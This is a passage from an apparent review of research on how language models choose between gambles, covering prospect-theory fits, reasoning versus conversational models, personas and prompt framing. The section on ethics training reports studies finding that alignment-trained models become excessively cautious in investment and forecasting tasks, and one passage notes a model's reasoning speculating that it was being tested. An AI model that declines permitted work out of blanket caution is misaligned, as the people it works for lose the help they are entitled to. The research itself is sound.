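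The conversational models also scored much lower than the reasoning models when gains were turned into losses. On this test, a model scores 1 if its preference reverses exactly, as that of economicus does. It scores 0 if it always chooses the same option, for instance by taking both a sure gain of 3,500 and a sure loss of 3,500. The test differs from the framing test that Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3, in which both versions led to the same final sums.

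People scored more like the reasoning models on both measures, which surprised Ge and colleagues. This result has two likely explanations. First, Kahneman and Tversky's reflection effect is a reversal of preferences between gains and losses, so typical human choices score high on the second measure. Second, the study treats all the participants as one chooser. If half of them take each option in every version of a question, the group scores a perfect 1 on both measures, even if every individual is inconsistent. The human group was much less decisive than the models.

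Most models came closer to economicus when Ge and colleagues asked for a one-sentence explanation than when they asked for only the answer letter. Asking for a brief mathematical explanation often moved them back, and Claude Haiku did worse with either explanation than with none. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, but Gemini-2.5-Pro behaved like the conversational models.

The wording of the request may explain why mathematics helped less than a single sentence. The request mentioned the letter of the chosen option before the explanation, so a conversational model that follows this order chooses before it begins to calculate. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether explaining before choosing has a different effect.

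### Described odds and past outcomes

People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them. Ge and colleagues looked for a similar effect in models by replacing the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from the same gamble. An 80% chance of 5,000 might become a list of 16 5,000s and four 0s. The researchers call the resulting change in behaviour the description-history gap.

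When given histories, all the leading companies' models moved away from economicus and closer to people. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved a little, Gemini-2.5-Pro somewhat more, and the conversational models a great deal. Nearly all the open models, including those trained to reason, also had a large gap. People moved towards economicus, which partly explains why the reasoning models resembled them more.

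A plausible explanation is that histories require more arithmetic. A model can evaluate a described gamble with one multiplication, but it has to count or add up the outcomes in a history. When Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the choices from histories, the exponent and γ were between 0.98 and 1.01 for the three leading reasoning models. A model that averaged the payoffs would produce such values. For the four conversational models, the exponent ranged from 0.83 to 1.57, and the theory predicted their choices poorly.

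The length of the text is not the problem, since a hundred payoffs fill only a small part of what these models can read at once, and many models came closer to economicus with 100 payoffs than with 20. Longer histories are also less misleading. The 80% chance of 5,000 pays less on average than the sure 3,500 about 9% of the time in 20 draws, but less than 1% of the time in 100 draws.

### Learning from feedback

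In Ge and colleagues' experiment, the models read a finished history. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash build up a history over 100 rounds. In each round, the model chose between two options and then saw the payoffs of both. The researchers either left the earlier rounds in the conversation or repeated the full record in every prompt. They also gave the tasks to 110 people.

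In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky one gave 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise lost 10. The risky option lost 0.1 points per round on average, yet people chose it 71% of the time and the models 74% to 90%. A second task reversed the signs, so the risky option usually lost 1 point but occasionally gave 10. It was now better on average, but people chose it only 28% of the time and the models 14% to 49%. In both tasks, people and models behaved as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did.

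The averages do not show that the models and people learned differently. Across the tasks, 78% to 91% of the models' choices were for the option that had given more points in the previous round, compared with 67% of people's choices. In the first task, always following this rule would mean choosing the risky option about 90% of the time, because it gave more points in about 90% of rounds. GPT-4o mini chose it at the same rate when it could see the full record. After a loss of 10 points, the models usually avoided the risky option for one round, then went back to it.

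People reacted to rare events in a more complicated way than the models did. After choosing the risky option, they switched away 22% of the time if they won 1 point and 33% of the time if they lost 10. But people who had chosen the safe option were also more likely to switch to the risky one after it lost 10 points (58%) than after it won (48%). A surprise seems to make people change their choice, whichever option they had chosen. They also reacted least to a rare event three rounds after it, and then more strongly again. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this delayed reaction to a search for patterns, and found neither effect in the models.

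GPT-4o mini took the risky option 49% of the time in the second task when it saw the earlier rounds only as a conversation, which is one of the models' more human-looking figures. However, 92% of its choices matched another simple rule, which is to stay after a positive payoff and otherwise switch. Since the safe option paid 0 and the risky one usually lost, a player who follows this rule alternates between them and chooses each about half the time. This rule explains the 49% better than the idea that the model gave the rare win more weight than people did.

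Horowitz and Plonsky find it striking that the models neglected older rounds even though the prompt contained the complete record, from which they could have calculated the averages. But the models had to answer with a single character, so they could not write out any calculations. The results therefore come from two conversational models from 2024 that had to answer immediately. GPT-5.1's small description-history gap suggests that a reasoning model might use the record better.

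### Mathematical training or working before the answer

Ge and colleagues argue that training for mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two groups. Their best evidence comes from three pairs of open models, each with a conversational and a reasoning version. They fitted a form of prospect theory in which the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

where u is an option's subjective value and β measures decisiveness. At a β near zero, the model takes each option half the time. The higher β is, the more reliably it takes the option with the higher value. Ge and colleagues estimated β separately for gains and losses, within limits of 0.01 and 1,000. The table gives the results for described odds, with the mean squared error of the fit.

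| Model | β, gains | β, losses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 | 0.01 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 403 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 | 0.01 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 | 1,000 | 0.004 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 | 121 | 0.041 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

In every pair, the reasoning version was more decisive and more predictable. But a β of 0.01 does not necessarily mean that a model was undecided about losses. The formula does not account for the order of the options, so a model that always took the first one would also appear to choose at random.

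The fitted exponents are even less reliable as a measure of risk attitude. For GPT-5.1, this version of the theory gives an exponent of 0.87, which suggests mild caution, while a more standard version gives 1.33, which suggests risk-seeking. Both versions fit its choices almost perfectly. Three pairs of gambles are too few to determine the exponent, and Ge and colleagues advise against treating the parameters as precise.

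The two models in each pair are the same size, so size cannot explain the differences between them. The comparisons do not prove that mathematics is the cause, because training for reasoning also teaches a model to write out long reasoning before it answers. Separating the two effects would require one model trained on mathematics without long reasoning, and another trained on long reasoning about other subjects.

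Olmo 3 complicates the argument further. Its developers built the conversational version from an early version of the reasoning model, so the two shared some training, yet the conversational version still chose like other conversational models. The two versions differed clearly after the first stage of post-training. The two later stages changed little when the odds were described, but when histories were given instead, the reasoning version became far more predictable after the second stage.

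A cleaner test keeps the model the same and turns its reasoning on or off. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues did this in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) with Qwen3, which can answer with or without "thinking" first. They offered choices such as a sure $20 or a 40% chance of $55, with the gamble's expected value always 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter version switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble where the expected values were equal. Models without thinking often responded only weakly to expected value.

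Qwen3 had the same parameters in both modes, so at least in that model, writing out the reasoning must account for much of the difference. Training still determines whether the reasoning is good. When Hagendorff and colleagues told text-davinci-003 to use algebra on their puzzles, its correct answers rose from 5% to 28%, but its unusual mistakes also rose from 15% to 43%.

### Thinking models on classic choice tests

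Tak and colleagues also tested whether models obey the four axioms of expected utility theory. Under these axioms, a model should be able to compare any two options, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. As the chance of the better prize in a gamble rises, the model should switch from a sure amount to the gamble only once. If it prefers $30 to $20, it should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when both gambles otherwise pay $10.

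Thinking models obeyed the axioms more often in every family tested. For the last two axioms, the prompt included an instruction to maximise money, so those scores partly measure how well a model follows instructions. Without this instruction, the thinking models still followed expected value when choosing between gambles and sure amounts.

Tak and colleagues also tested the models on coin flips that could win or lose between $5 and $14. With thinking on, both Qwen3 models had a loss aversion parameter (lambda) of about 1, like other models that follow expected value. According to the fitted formula, several models without thinking were more willing to accept a flip when the possible loss was larger. Tak and colleagues treat this as a failure to understand the task rather than a preference.

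Thinking did not make the models sensible about money in general. Qwen3-4B would sell household items such as a mug or a notebook for $5.17 on average but pay $7.89 to buy them, so anyone trading with it could earn $2.72 per item. People usually ask more for an item they own than they would pay for it. Qwen3-4B also required less compensation for longer waits than for shorter ones, although the 8-billion-parameter version did not. Thinking may have helped less on these tasks because they have no obvious formula like expected value.

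Most models also strongly preferred to bet on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls over one with an unknown mix. This preference does not reduce average winnings if the unknown urn is equally likely to favour either colour, though it looks like extreme caution.

### Fear in the prompt and inside the model

Fear tends to make people avoid gambles. Tak and colleagues tried to produce this effect in a model using two methods, neither of which shows that a model feels fear. In the first, they prompted the model to pretend to be a frightened person. In the second, they added a pattern of adjustable strength, derived from emotional and neutral texts, to the model's internal activity, much as Kocielnik and colleagues did with personality.

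With the prompt, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however favourable the odds, and rejected every coin flip, so the researchers could not estimate lambda. The change in internal activity had a smaller effect. The model became more cautious but still gambled more often as the gamble improved. It seemed to accept a coin flip only if the possible gain exceeded the possible loss by some extra amount, however small the loss.

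The written reasoning suggests why the two methods differed. After the prompt, the larger Qwen3-8B calmly discussed what a frightened person would do and chose accordingly. After a strong change to its internal activity, its text became panicked and mentioned shaking. It also repeated itself and lost track of the question, at one point looking for the worse option. Tak and colleagues consider the internal method more human-like because its effects are gradual. But some of the change at high strength may come from damage to the model's reasoning, and the results were less reliable than with the prompt. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, the prompt sometimes produced the cleaner effect.

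### Calculation, recognition or a settled attitude

A reasoning model that looks risk-neutral may be calculating expected value. It may instead recognise a psychology test and give the answer it takes to be correct, or it may have a settled attitude to risk that is close to neutral. These explanations can overlap, since a model might start to calculate because it recognises a test, but they predict different responses to changes in the test.

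| Change to the test | If it calculates | If it recognises the test | If it has a settled attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid working before the answer | Choices become erratic, especially with awkward numbers | Familiar gambles still get the textbook answer | The same degree of caution remains |
| Hide the gamble in an ordinary task, with the same numbers | No change | Choices change | No change |
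| Make the gamble worth 1% more than the sure amount | It takes the gamble | It takes the gamble if it sees a test of expected value | It takes the gamble only if 1% makes up for the risk |
| Ask for prices as well as choices | Prices equal expected values | Each format gets its own typical answer | Prices and choices show the same caution |

Calculation is the best-supported explanation, mainly because Qwen3 behaves differently with thinking on. Mikaelson and colleagues also propose that it explains why newer models are closer to risk-neutral. In their experiments, models made risk-neutral choices when their written reasoning covered only expected value, or weighed other factors but still favoured the higher expected value. They chose cautiously when the reasoning dwelt on other factors. This evidence is reliable only if the written reasoning reflects how the model decides, which it does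 not always do. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, it concluded in its reasoning that it was "Indifferent" because it cannot receive money, then answered $30.

In the same reasoning, the model repeatedly raised the possibility that the user was testing it. This is a clear case of recognition, but it does not show that this affected the answer. A gamble presented as an ordinary decision, such as a choice between two suppliers with different chances of late delivery, would be better evidence. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that military scenarios produced far larger framing effects than civilian ones. Neither a model that only calculated from the numbers nor one with a single fixed attitude to risk would respond to the setting this way.

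When a gamble and a sure amount have the same expected value, calculation cannot decide between them, so the choice may reveal an attitude to risk. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, the five models that followed expected value most closely took the gamble in only 14% to 38% of these ties. This could be mild caution or just a rule for breaking ties, and testing a gamble worth 1% more than the sure amount would help to tell which. GPT-5 nano had the lowest figure, 14%, but it took the gamble in 44% of ties when it saw all the questions in one prompt. A settled attitude should not depend so much on how many questions the model sees at a time.

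The prices models put on gambles are also evidence against a settled attitude to risk. The LessWrong post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that models chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one, and warns against relying on the highest reasoning settings alone to prevent this. It does not establish whether the models learned the pattern from examples of such reversals or whether the two prompts elicited different ways of answering, each consistent in itself. The post suggests asking for both answers in the same session, in varying order, to see whether the contradiction persists.

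## What shifts a model's choices: training, personas and text in the prompt

When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as a frightened person, it almost stopped gambling. A model's choices can also shift after further training, or when the prompt reports what other people chose or presents the gamble as a military crisis. These shifts are easy to produce, but they are harder to interpret because the experimenter's text often describes the behaviour that the model then shows.

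### Reports of what people chose

Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that they had equal value but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure amount in one of the currencies. When the sure amount was also 10, both options were worth the same, and in 37.5% of runs the model took the sure amount if it was in the popular currency but not if it was in the other. When the sure amount was 5, taking it halved the expected winnings, but the model still showed this pattern in 17% of runs.

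In a second experiment, the reports described people choosing 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the two currencies equally would do the same, so the reports gave no evidence of a preference. The models still favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before, and in every run GPT-4o's written answer treated the reports as evidence that people preferred it. This is a mistake in reasoning, but the prompt encouraged it with the statement that people "tend to treat them differently".

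The researchers then tested loss aversion with coin flips that win 6 dollars or lose between 2 and 7. Each model first read about an invented experiment with the same flips. In one version the participants were loss-averse, and half refused to risk 3 dollars while 75% refused to risk 6. In the other they were gain-seeking, and most accepted every flip except the one that could lose 7. The prompt gave the number of participants as either 10,583 or 43. The table shows the average lambda.

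| Invented participants | GPT-4o, 10,583 people | GPT-4o, 43 people | Qwen, 10,583 people | Qwen, 43 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Qwen seems to have copied the majority's choice on each flip. A chooser who risks 3 dollars but not 4 scores 1.75 on this list, and one who risks 6 but not 7 scores 0.93. GPT-4o moved much less, by less than one step on the list.

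Yechiam and Tarabeih see the models' insensitivity to sample size as a sign of shallow copying. That interpretation is reasonable for some of the flips. If 60% of 43 people refuse a gamble, the share in the wider population could easily be half, whereas 75% is a fairly clear majority. But sample size matters for estimating what people in general prefer, and the prompt asked the models what they would choose themselves, so neither sample would have changed the answer of a model with a settled attitude of its own.

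### Reading the research on loss aversion

In the last experiment, the models read either no research or the abstract of one of the three meta-analyses of human loss aversion discussed earlier. GPT-4o's lambda was 1.09 without any research. It rose to 1.79 after the abstract by Brown, Imai and colleagues, who estimated human lambda at 1.96, and was 1.04 after the one by Yechiam and Zeif, who estimated it at 1.07. Qwen reacted far less, with lambdas of 1.17 and 1.05 after the same two abstracts. When GPT-4o read the full papers, its lambda was 1.52 after the first and 1.08 after the second.

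Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about a bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies. They find it paradoxical that a paper describing loss aversion as a bias makes a model more loss-averse. However, they instructed the models to answer using "only" the information provided. The abstract's main information about how to weigh a loss is its estimate of lambda, so using that estimate is close to following instructions.

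GPT-4o's score fits this explanation. Someone with a lambda of 1.96 accepts a coin flip that can win 6 dollars or lose 3, because 6/3 = 2 is above 1.96, but refuses one that can win 6 or lose 4, because 6/4 = 1.5 is below it. The scoring formula gives this person (6/4 + 6/3) / 2 = 1.75, close to GPT-4o's 1.79. The experiment with invented participants did not include the instruction, so the instruction cannot explain the copying there.

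The experiment also does not show how training on such papers affects a model, because GPT-4o had the same parameters in every condition. Its training text probably includes many accounts of loss aversion, yet with no research in the prompt it weighed gains and losses almost equally. If training on these accounts had the same effect as including them in the prompt, GPT-4o should have given losses more weight. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with and without the papers, much as Kumar and colleagues did with documents about users of AI.

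The copying also depends on how the questions are presented. When GPT-4o answered all the coin-flip questions at once, the invented participants affected only its answer to the even bet, where copying them cost nothing on average.

### The story around a gamble

A prompt can change a model's choices without reporting anyone's behaviour. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne gave language models the same three options in several stories. The options were half a point for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point, and a 25% chance of 2 points, so each had an expected value of half a point. Each story had one version about gaining something and one about preventing a loss.

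Payne tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking. The safe option scored 0, the middle option 1 and the riskiest 2. The framing effect is the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version, so it can range from −2 to 2. A positive effect means more risk-taking in the loss version, as prospect theory predicts. The averages below come from Payne's figures for the five models.

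| Story | Average framing effect | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.67 | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.43 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.32 | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.19 | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Company merger | −0.03 | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Trade route | −0.04 | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Career change | −0.51 | −0.60 to −0.37 |

These figures only partly support Payne's summary that military scenarios have far larger framing effects than civilian ones. The two territorial disputes produced larger effects than the merger, but a sports story produced the largest effect, and the career story reversed the effect in every model.

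The two versions of the championship story describe different games, which could explain the result without prospect theory. In the gain version, the score is tied with two minutes left, so even a half-point lead could win the title. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind and will lose if the gap stays the same. A coach who only wants to win has good reason to play safe in the first game and gamble in the second, whether or not losses weigh more than gains. GPT-4o gave this kind of reason when it chose the all-out attack. The career story has a similar problem, because a guaranteed job is more attractive when the rest of the industry is laying people off.

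The language of the prompt may matter too. In the French version of the border dispute, the models chose the most aggressive option in 12 of 245 valid answers, compared with only once in the three English geopolitical stories combined. This is a single translated story, so the difference could come from particular word choices rather than from French itself.

### The same choice in mathematics

Payne then removed the story and gave GPT-4o and o3 the options in mathematical notation, and the framing effects disappeared. In 200 runs each, o3 always answered that the options were equally good, and GPT-4o did so 196 times. Payne concludes that the models' biases are embedded in the language of the stories.

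However, the mathematical prompt was not a neutral version of the stories, because it defined the value of a change as its size and asked for the action with the highest expected value. Anyone who accepts that definition is risk-neutral and weighs gains and losses equally, so the prompt ruled out the biases it was meant to detect. A better comparison would state the chances and points in plain words, without a story, and ask the model which option it prefers.

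When Payne required a single answer, both models took the sure half point in all 399 valid runs. Payne interprets this as a pre-existing aversion to variance. In one excerpt, o3 calls the risk-free option a natural tie-breaker, which supports this interpretation. But the sure option was also listed first, which may have contributed.

The results show that a model can calculate expected values and still be swayed by a story. By Payne's count, o3 worked out the expected values in about 85% of its answers to the military stories, yet it took more risk in the loss versions. Reasoning models were no less affected than the others. The options had equal expected values, which makes this less surprising, since the calculation gave no reason to prefer one over another. A better test would raise one option's expected value by 20% and check whether the story could still lead a model to reject it.

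### Training for ethics

Unlike prompts, alignment training changes a model's parameters. It is the part of post-training meant to make a model act in line with human values. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) tested whether it also makes a model more cautious. They started with a version of the small open model Mistral 7B that had little alignment training. They trained one copy on examples of harmless answers, one on helpful answers and one on honest answers, with about 60 examples in each set. They trained a fourth copy on all three sets.

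Each copy then had $10 and could invest any part of it, with an even chance of doubling the investment or losing it. The original model invested $6.98 on average. The harmless copy invested exactly $5 every time, the helpful copy averaged $4.98, and the copy trained on all three sets averaged $1.82. When asked directly, that last copy described itself as risk-averse about 98% of the time. It still invested the least when every copy was prompted to be risk-loving.

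These amounts are hard to convert into a risk attitude because the investment was a fair bet, with an expected profit of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 per dollar. Under expected utility theory, even a slightly risk-averse chooser should invest nothing and a risk-seeking one should invest everything, so neither $5 nor $1.82 fits. A model that always answers $5 may just be picking the midpoint. Investing less also did not reduce the expected profit, so this task cannot demonstrate the underinvestment that Ouyang and colleagues warn about.

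Their other tests are more realistic. In one, the models divided money between US shares and ten-year government bonds after seeing historical returns and their variability. With figures from outside recessions, the original model put 54% into shares and the copy trained on all three sets put in 35%. With figures from recessions, the original put in 43% and the copy 4%. The copy's drop may partly reflect good judgement, since returns on shares are usually poor in recessions.

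In another test, the models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and forecast how each company's investment spending would change. Scores ran from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase. The average fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 for the copy trained on all three sets. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as excessive caution. But "no change" and "no information is provided" both scored 0, so the drop may reflect more noncommittal answers rather than more pessimistic ones. Training on only one of the three sets improved the forecasts.

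### A larger test of the same idea

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) repeated the training with five models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They estimate that a 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduces its risk-taking by 2% to 8%. For a model that invests 5 dollars, this would be a drop of 10 to 40 cents. In a separate comparison of 50 models, those with higher safety or ethics ratings also tended to choose more cautiously.

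The new investment task has a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. If the winnings are added to the returned stake, each dollar invested earns 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = 0.155, or about 15 cents, on average. Investing less therefore lowers expected earnings, which makes this a better test than the fair bet. But the wording is slightly ambiguous. If the winnings include the stake, each dollar invested loses about 17 cents on average, so even a risk-neutral model that interpreted the task this way would be right to invest nothing.

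Training one model and measuring it before and after is stronger evidence than comparing 50 models that also differ in size, age and maker. It is less clear which feature of the training causes the caution. Some harmless examples are refusals, such as declining to explain how to build a bomb, and a model that learns to decline requests might decline investments too. Ouyang and colleagues reply that the helpful and honest examples also lowered investment, though they had nothing to do with risk. But short, careful answers of any kind might have this effect. Training another copy on the same number of careful answers about neutral subjects, such as cooking or grammar, would test this.

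The training set also had just 178 examples, and the models learned only to imitate the answers. Companies use far more data and usually add further stages of training, so the results do not show how much caution their own alignment training produces. Newer models have gone through extensive post-training, yet many choose close to risk-neutrally on price lists, perhaps because mathematical training makes them more likely to choose by expected value. Departures from neutrality can also begin before post-training, since Marks and Vollberg's base model already rated gains more strongly than losses.

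### Personality as a list of adjectives

Giving a model a role takes much less work than training it. In the trust games, telling a chatbot to be selfish changed how much it returned more than switching to another chatbot did, but the word "selfish" describes how to play. Personality traits are a subtler test because they don't directly specify a choice.

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), by researchers at the bank NatWest and University College London, first tested GPT-4o without a persona. Instructed to think step by step, the model named the smallest sure amount it would accept in place of each gamble. Its answers nearly always equalled the gamble's expected value. For a 50% chance of 100 dollars, its median answer was 50 dollars, compared with 36 dollars for Tversky and Kahneman's students.

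The researchers then gave GPT-4o personas based on the Big Five personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each persona listed adjectives for one trait, with words such as "very" or "extremely" to set the trait's strength. They fitted prospect theory to the resulting prices, with separate exponents for gains and losses.

Openness had the clearest relation to risk. It correlated at 0.63 with the exponent for gains, 0.44 with the exponent for losses and −0.55 with lambda. More open personas were thus less cautious about gains, less inclined to gamble over losses and less loss-averse. The researchers point out that openness is also the trait most closely linked to risk-taking in people. However, no persona made GPT-4o risk-seeking for gains or risk-averse for losses. At most, openness made it roughly neutral about gains.

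The adjectives suggest a simpler explanation. The low-openness persona is described as "unintelligent", "unanalytical" and "unsophisticated", while the high-openness one is "intelligent" and "analytical". A model may value gambles badly when playing an unanalytical person and move closer to expected value as the persona becomes more analytical. Both exponents would then rise towards 1 and stop there, which fits the results. The extraversion adjectives include "bold" and "adventurous and daring", which are much closer to risk-taking, but extraversion's correlation with the exponent for gains was only 0.28. Removing the adjectives about intelligence from the openness persona would test this explanation.

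The relation did not hold for the older GPT-4-Turbo, where greater openness went with more caution about gains overall. The model followed the human pattern within the personas built from low-openness adjectives and within those built from high-openness adjectives, but not between the two groups, where the adjectives themselves changed. GPT-4-Turbo therefore seems to have responded more to particular words than to a single scale of openness.

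### Rich and poor at a slot machine

The persona text is much more prescriptive in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026). GPT-4.1 played slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person, and could bet or stop in each of up to 50 rounds. A winning bet paid double. Bets won half the time on one machine and 35% of the time on another, and on a third the chance of winning rose after each loss. The prompt did not include the odds. Each persona played 150 sessions.

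| Persona | Starting money | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 |
| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 |

The number of rounds includes the one in which the model stops, so the rich persona's 166 rounds over 150 sessions contain only 16 bets. Judging by the average bet, these were about $100 each. The rich persona never played in roughly nine sessions out of ten. The poor persona's average bet was $6.74, or 13.5% of its starting money, compared with 4.5% for the middle-income persona.

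Dubedy notes that the prompt did not specify how long to play or how much to bet, and argues that GPT-4.1 therefore reproduced the predictions of prospect theory without instruction. However, the goals in the prompt told one persona to avoid risk and another to take it, and each did so. The personas' starting money also differed 200-fold, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of wealth from that of the goal. Swapping the rich and poor personas' goals would separate the two effects.

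The link to prospect theory is also weak because the theory predicts risk-seeking over losses, and a player who starts with 50 dollars has not lost anything yet. Dubedy acknowledges that GPT-4.1 may just be completing a stereotype of rich and poor people, but suggests that the distinction may not matter much if both explanations predict the same behaviour. Their predictions could differ in other cases, such as a rich person who has just lost half their fortune.

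When playing the slot machine as the poor persona, GPT-4.1 was supposed to take calculated risks, but its rating of the risk hardly changed over the rounds (a correlation of 0.03 with the round number). On a 100-point scale, it rated the machine that won half the time only about 6 points fairer than the one that won 35% of the time, which loses an average of 30 cents per dollar bet. The persona seems to have influenced the model's assessment more than the payoffs did.

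### Demographic labels

A persona's age, disability or sexual orientation doesn't specify an attitude to risk, so any change in the model's choices must come from associations it has learned. In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested such labels on GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They adapted the lotteries of Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen, which Wang and colleagues also used. Each model completed these 300 times without a persona, then again with human characteristics added to the prompt.

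Without a persona, the models were generally risk-averse and loss-averse and gave too much weight to small probabilities, though to different degrees. Claude 3 Opus became more risk-averse when it was given the persona of someone from a sexual minority or with a physical disability. Jia and colleagues think such differences could cause unfairness. If a model used in financial advice reacted the same way to a client's details, it might steer disabled clients towards safer investments with lower returns, whatever their wishes.

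It is unclear whether the model's association is accurate, because the human studies that Jia and colleagues cite disagree even about common characteristics such as gender. One Danish study found no gender difference, while a Dutch study found women more risk-averse and more loss-averse. Even an accurate group average would be a poor guide to an individual client's preferences.

In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues measured how well models' choices matched the caution expected of a given persona. The models chose reasonably in simple situations but did worse in more complex ones. A persona that produces believable choices between two gambles may therefore not do so in a realistic financial decision.

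## Whether a risk attitude carries over to other prompts, stakes and models

The same doubt applies to models without a persona. A model that is risk-neutral about 20 tokens might be cautious with a pension fund, or with the same 20 tokens in a differently worded question. Two studies from 2026 tested this, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In July, Sun and colleagues found that five of six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in three very different tasks. In November, a study by Mikaelson and colleagues from the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that the same model could be neutral in one setting and clearly cautious in another.

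### Stability and consistency

Mikaelson and colleagues call a model stable if it chooses the same way when only irrelevant details change, such as the layout of the options, and consistent if it chooses the same way when the task itself changes, for example its stakes, its subject or the person who benefits. GPT-3's sensitivity to small prompt changes was a lack of stability, and its apparent caution in the investment story was a lack of consistency.

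Inconsistency can be reasonable, unlike instability, which is a fault in almost any use. For example, a person might reasonably bet 10 dollars on a coin flip but refuse to bet their house. Still, a company that tests a model on small bets and then lets it manage people's savings needs to know if the model's risk attitude changes with the stakes, which the small bets would not have predicted.

A model can be stable without being consistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, the full-size GPT-5.6, made almost identical choices in nearly every version of a gamble for tokens, yet it became more cautious as sums of money grew. A model could also be consistent without being stable, for example if it accepted a sure 9 tokens when the sure amount came first but required 11 when the gamble came first, and did the same in every story and at every stake.

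### A ladder of sure amounts

Mikaelson and colleagues based many of their tests on the gamble they gave GPT-5.6, a 50% chance of 20 tokens against a sure amount, which rose from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. In the stability tests, each model answered each of these 11 questions 50 times. The researchers then fitted a curve to the share of runs in which it took the sure amount:

P(sure amount) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁s)))

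Here s is the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the point where the curve crosses 50%, which is −b₀/b₁.

A risk-neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 11. At 10 the options are equally good, so the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on how the model breaks the tie. The crossing is at about 9.5 if the model takes the sure 10, about 10.5 if it gambles, and 10 if it does each half the time. All three results are consistent with risk neutrality. Recent models mostly take the sure amount in a tie, which is why 9.5 appears so often in the results.

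Mikaelson and colleagues gave the ladder to 15 OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1 would therefore usually have accepted a sure 8 tokens, while GPT-5.6 followed expected value and took the sure amount when it equaled the gamble's expected value.

The smaller models moved toward risk neutrality less steadily. The smallest model in the GPT-4 generation scored 8.97, but its counterpart in the GPT-5.4 generation scored only 7.06. By GPT-5.6, the small models were also close to neutral. The researchers describe GPT-4.1 mini as risk-seeking because it scored 10.02, but a neutral model that split its ties evenly would score almost exactly that.

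### Drill sergeants and Tuesdays

To test stability, Mikaelson and colleagues changed details that should not matter to a chooser with a settled attitude. They swapped the order of the options, asked for the answer in three formats, and showed the sure amounts either all together or one per prompt. They also tested four newer models with 37 rewritten prompts, some of which imitated a drill sergeant, a legal contract or a detective story. The same four models saw 31 versions that differed by one added sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer."

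The table shows how much the certainty equivalent varied, in tokens. Lower figures mean steadier choices.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Wording of the whole prompt | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| One added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
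| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

The article's table shows Claude Opus 5 as the least stable of the four models on every measure, although one sentence in the text describes it as substantially more stable than the others. Changing only the order of the options moved its switching point by almost a token, whereas Ge and colleagues found that order hardly affected reasoning models.

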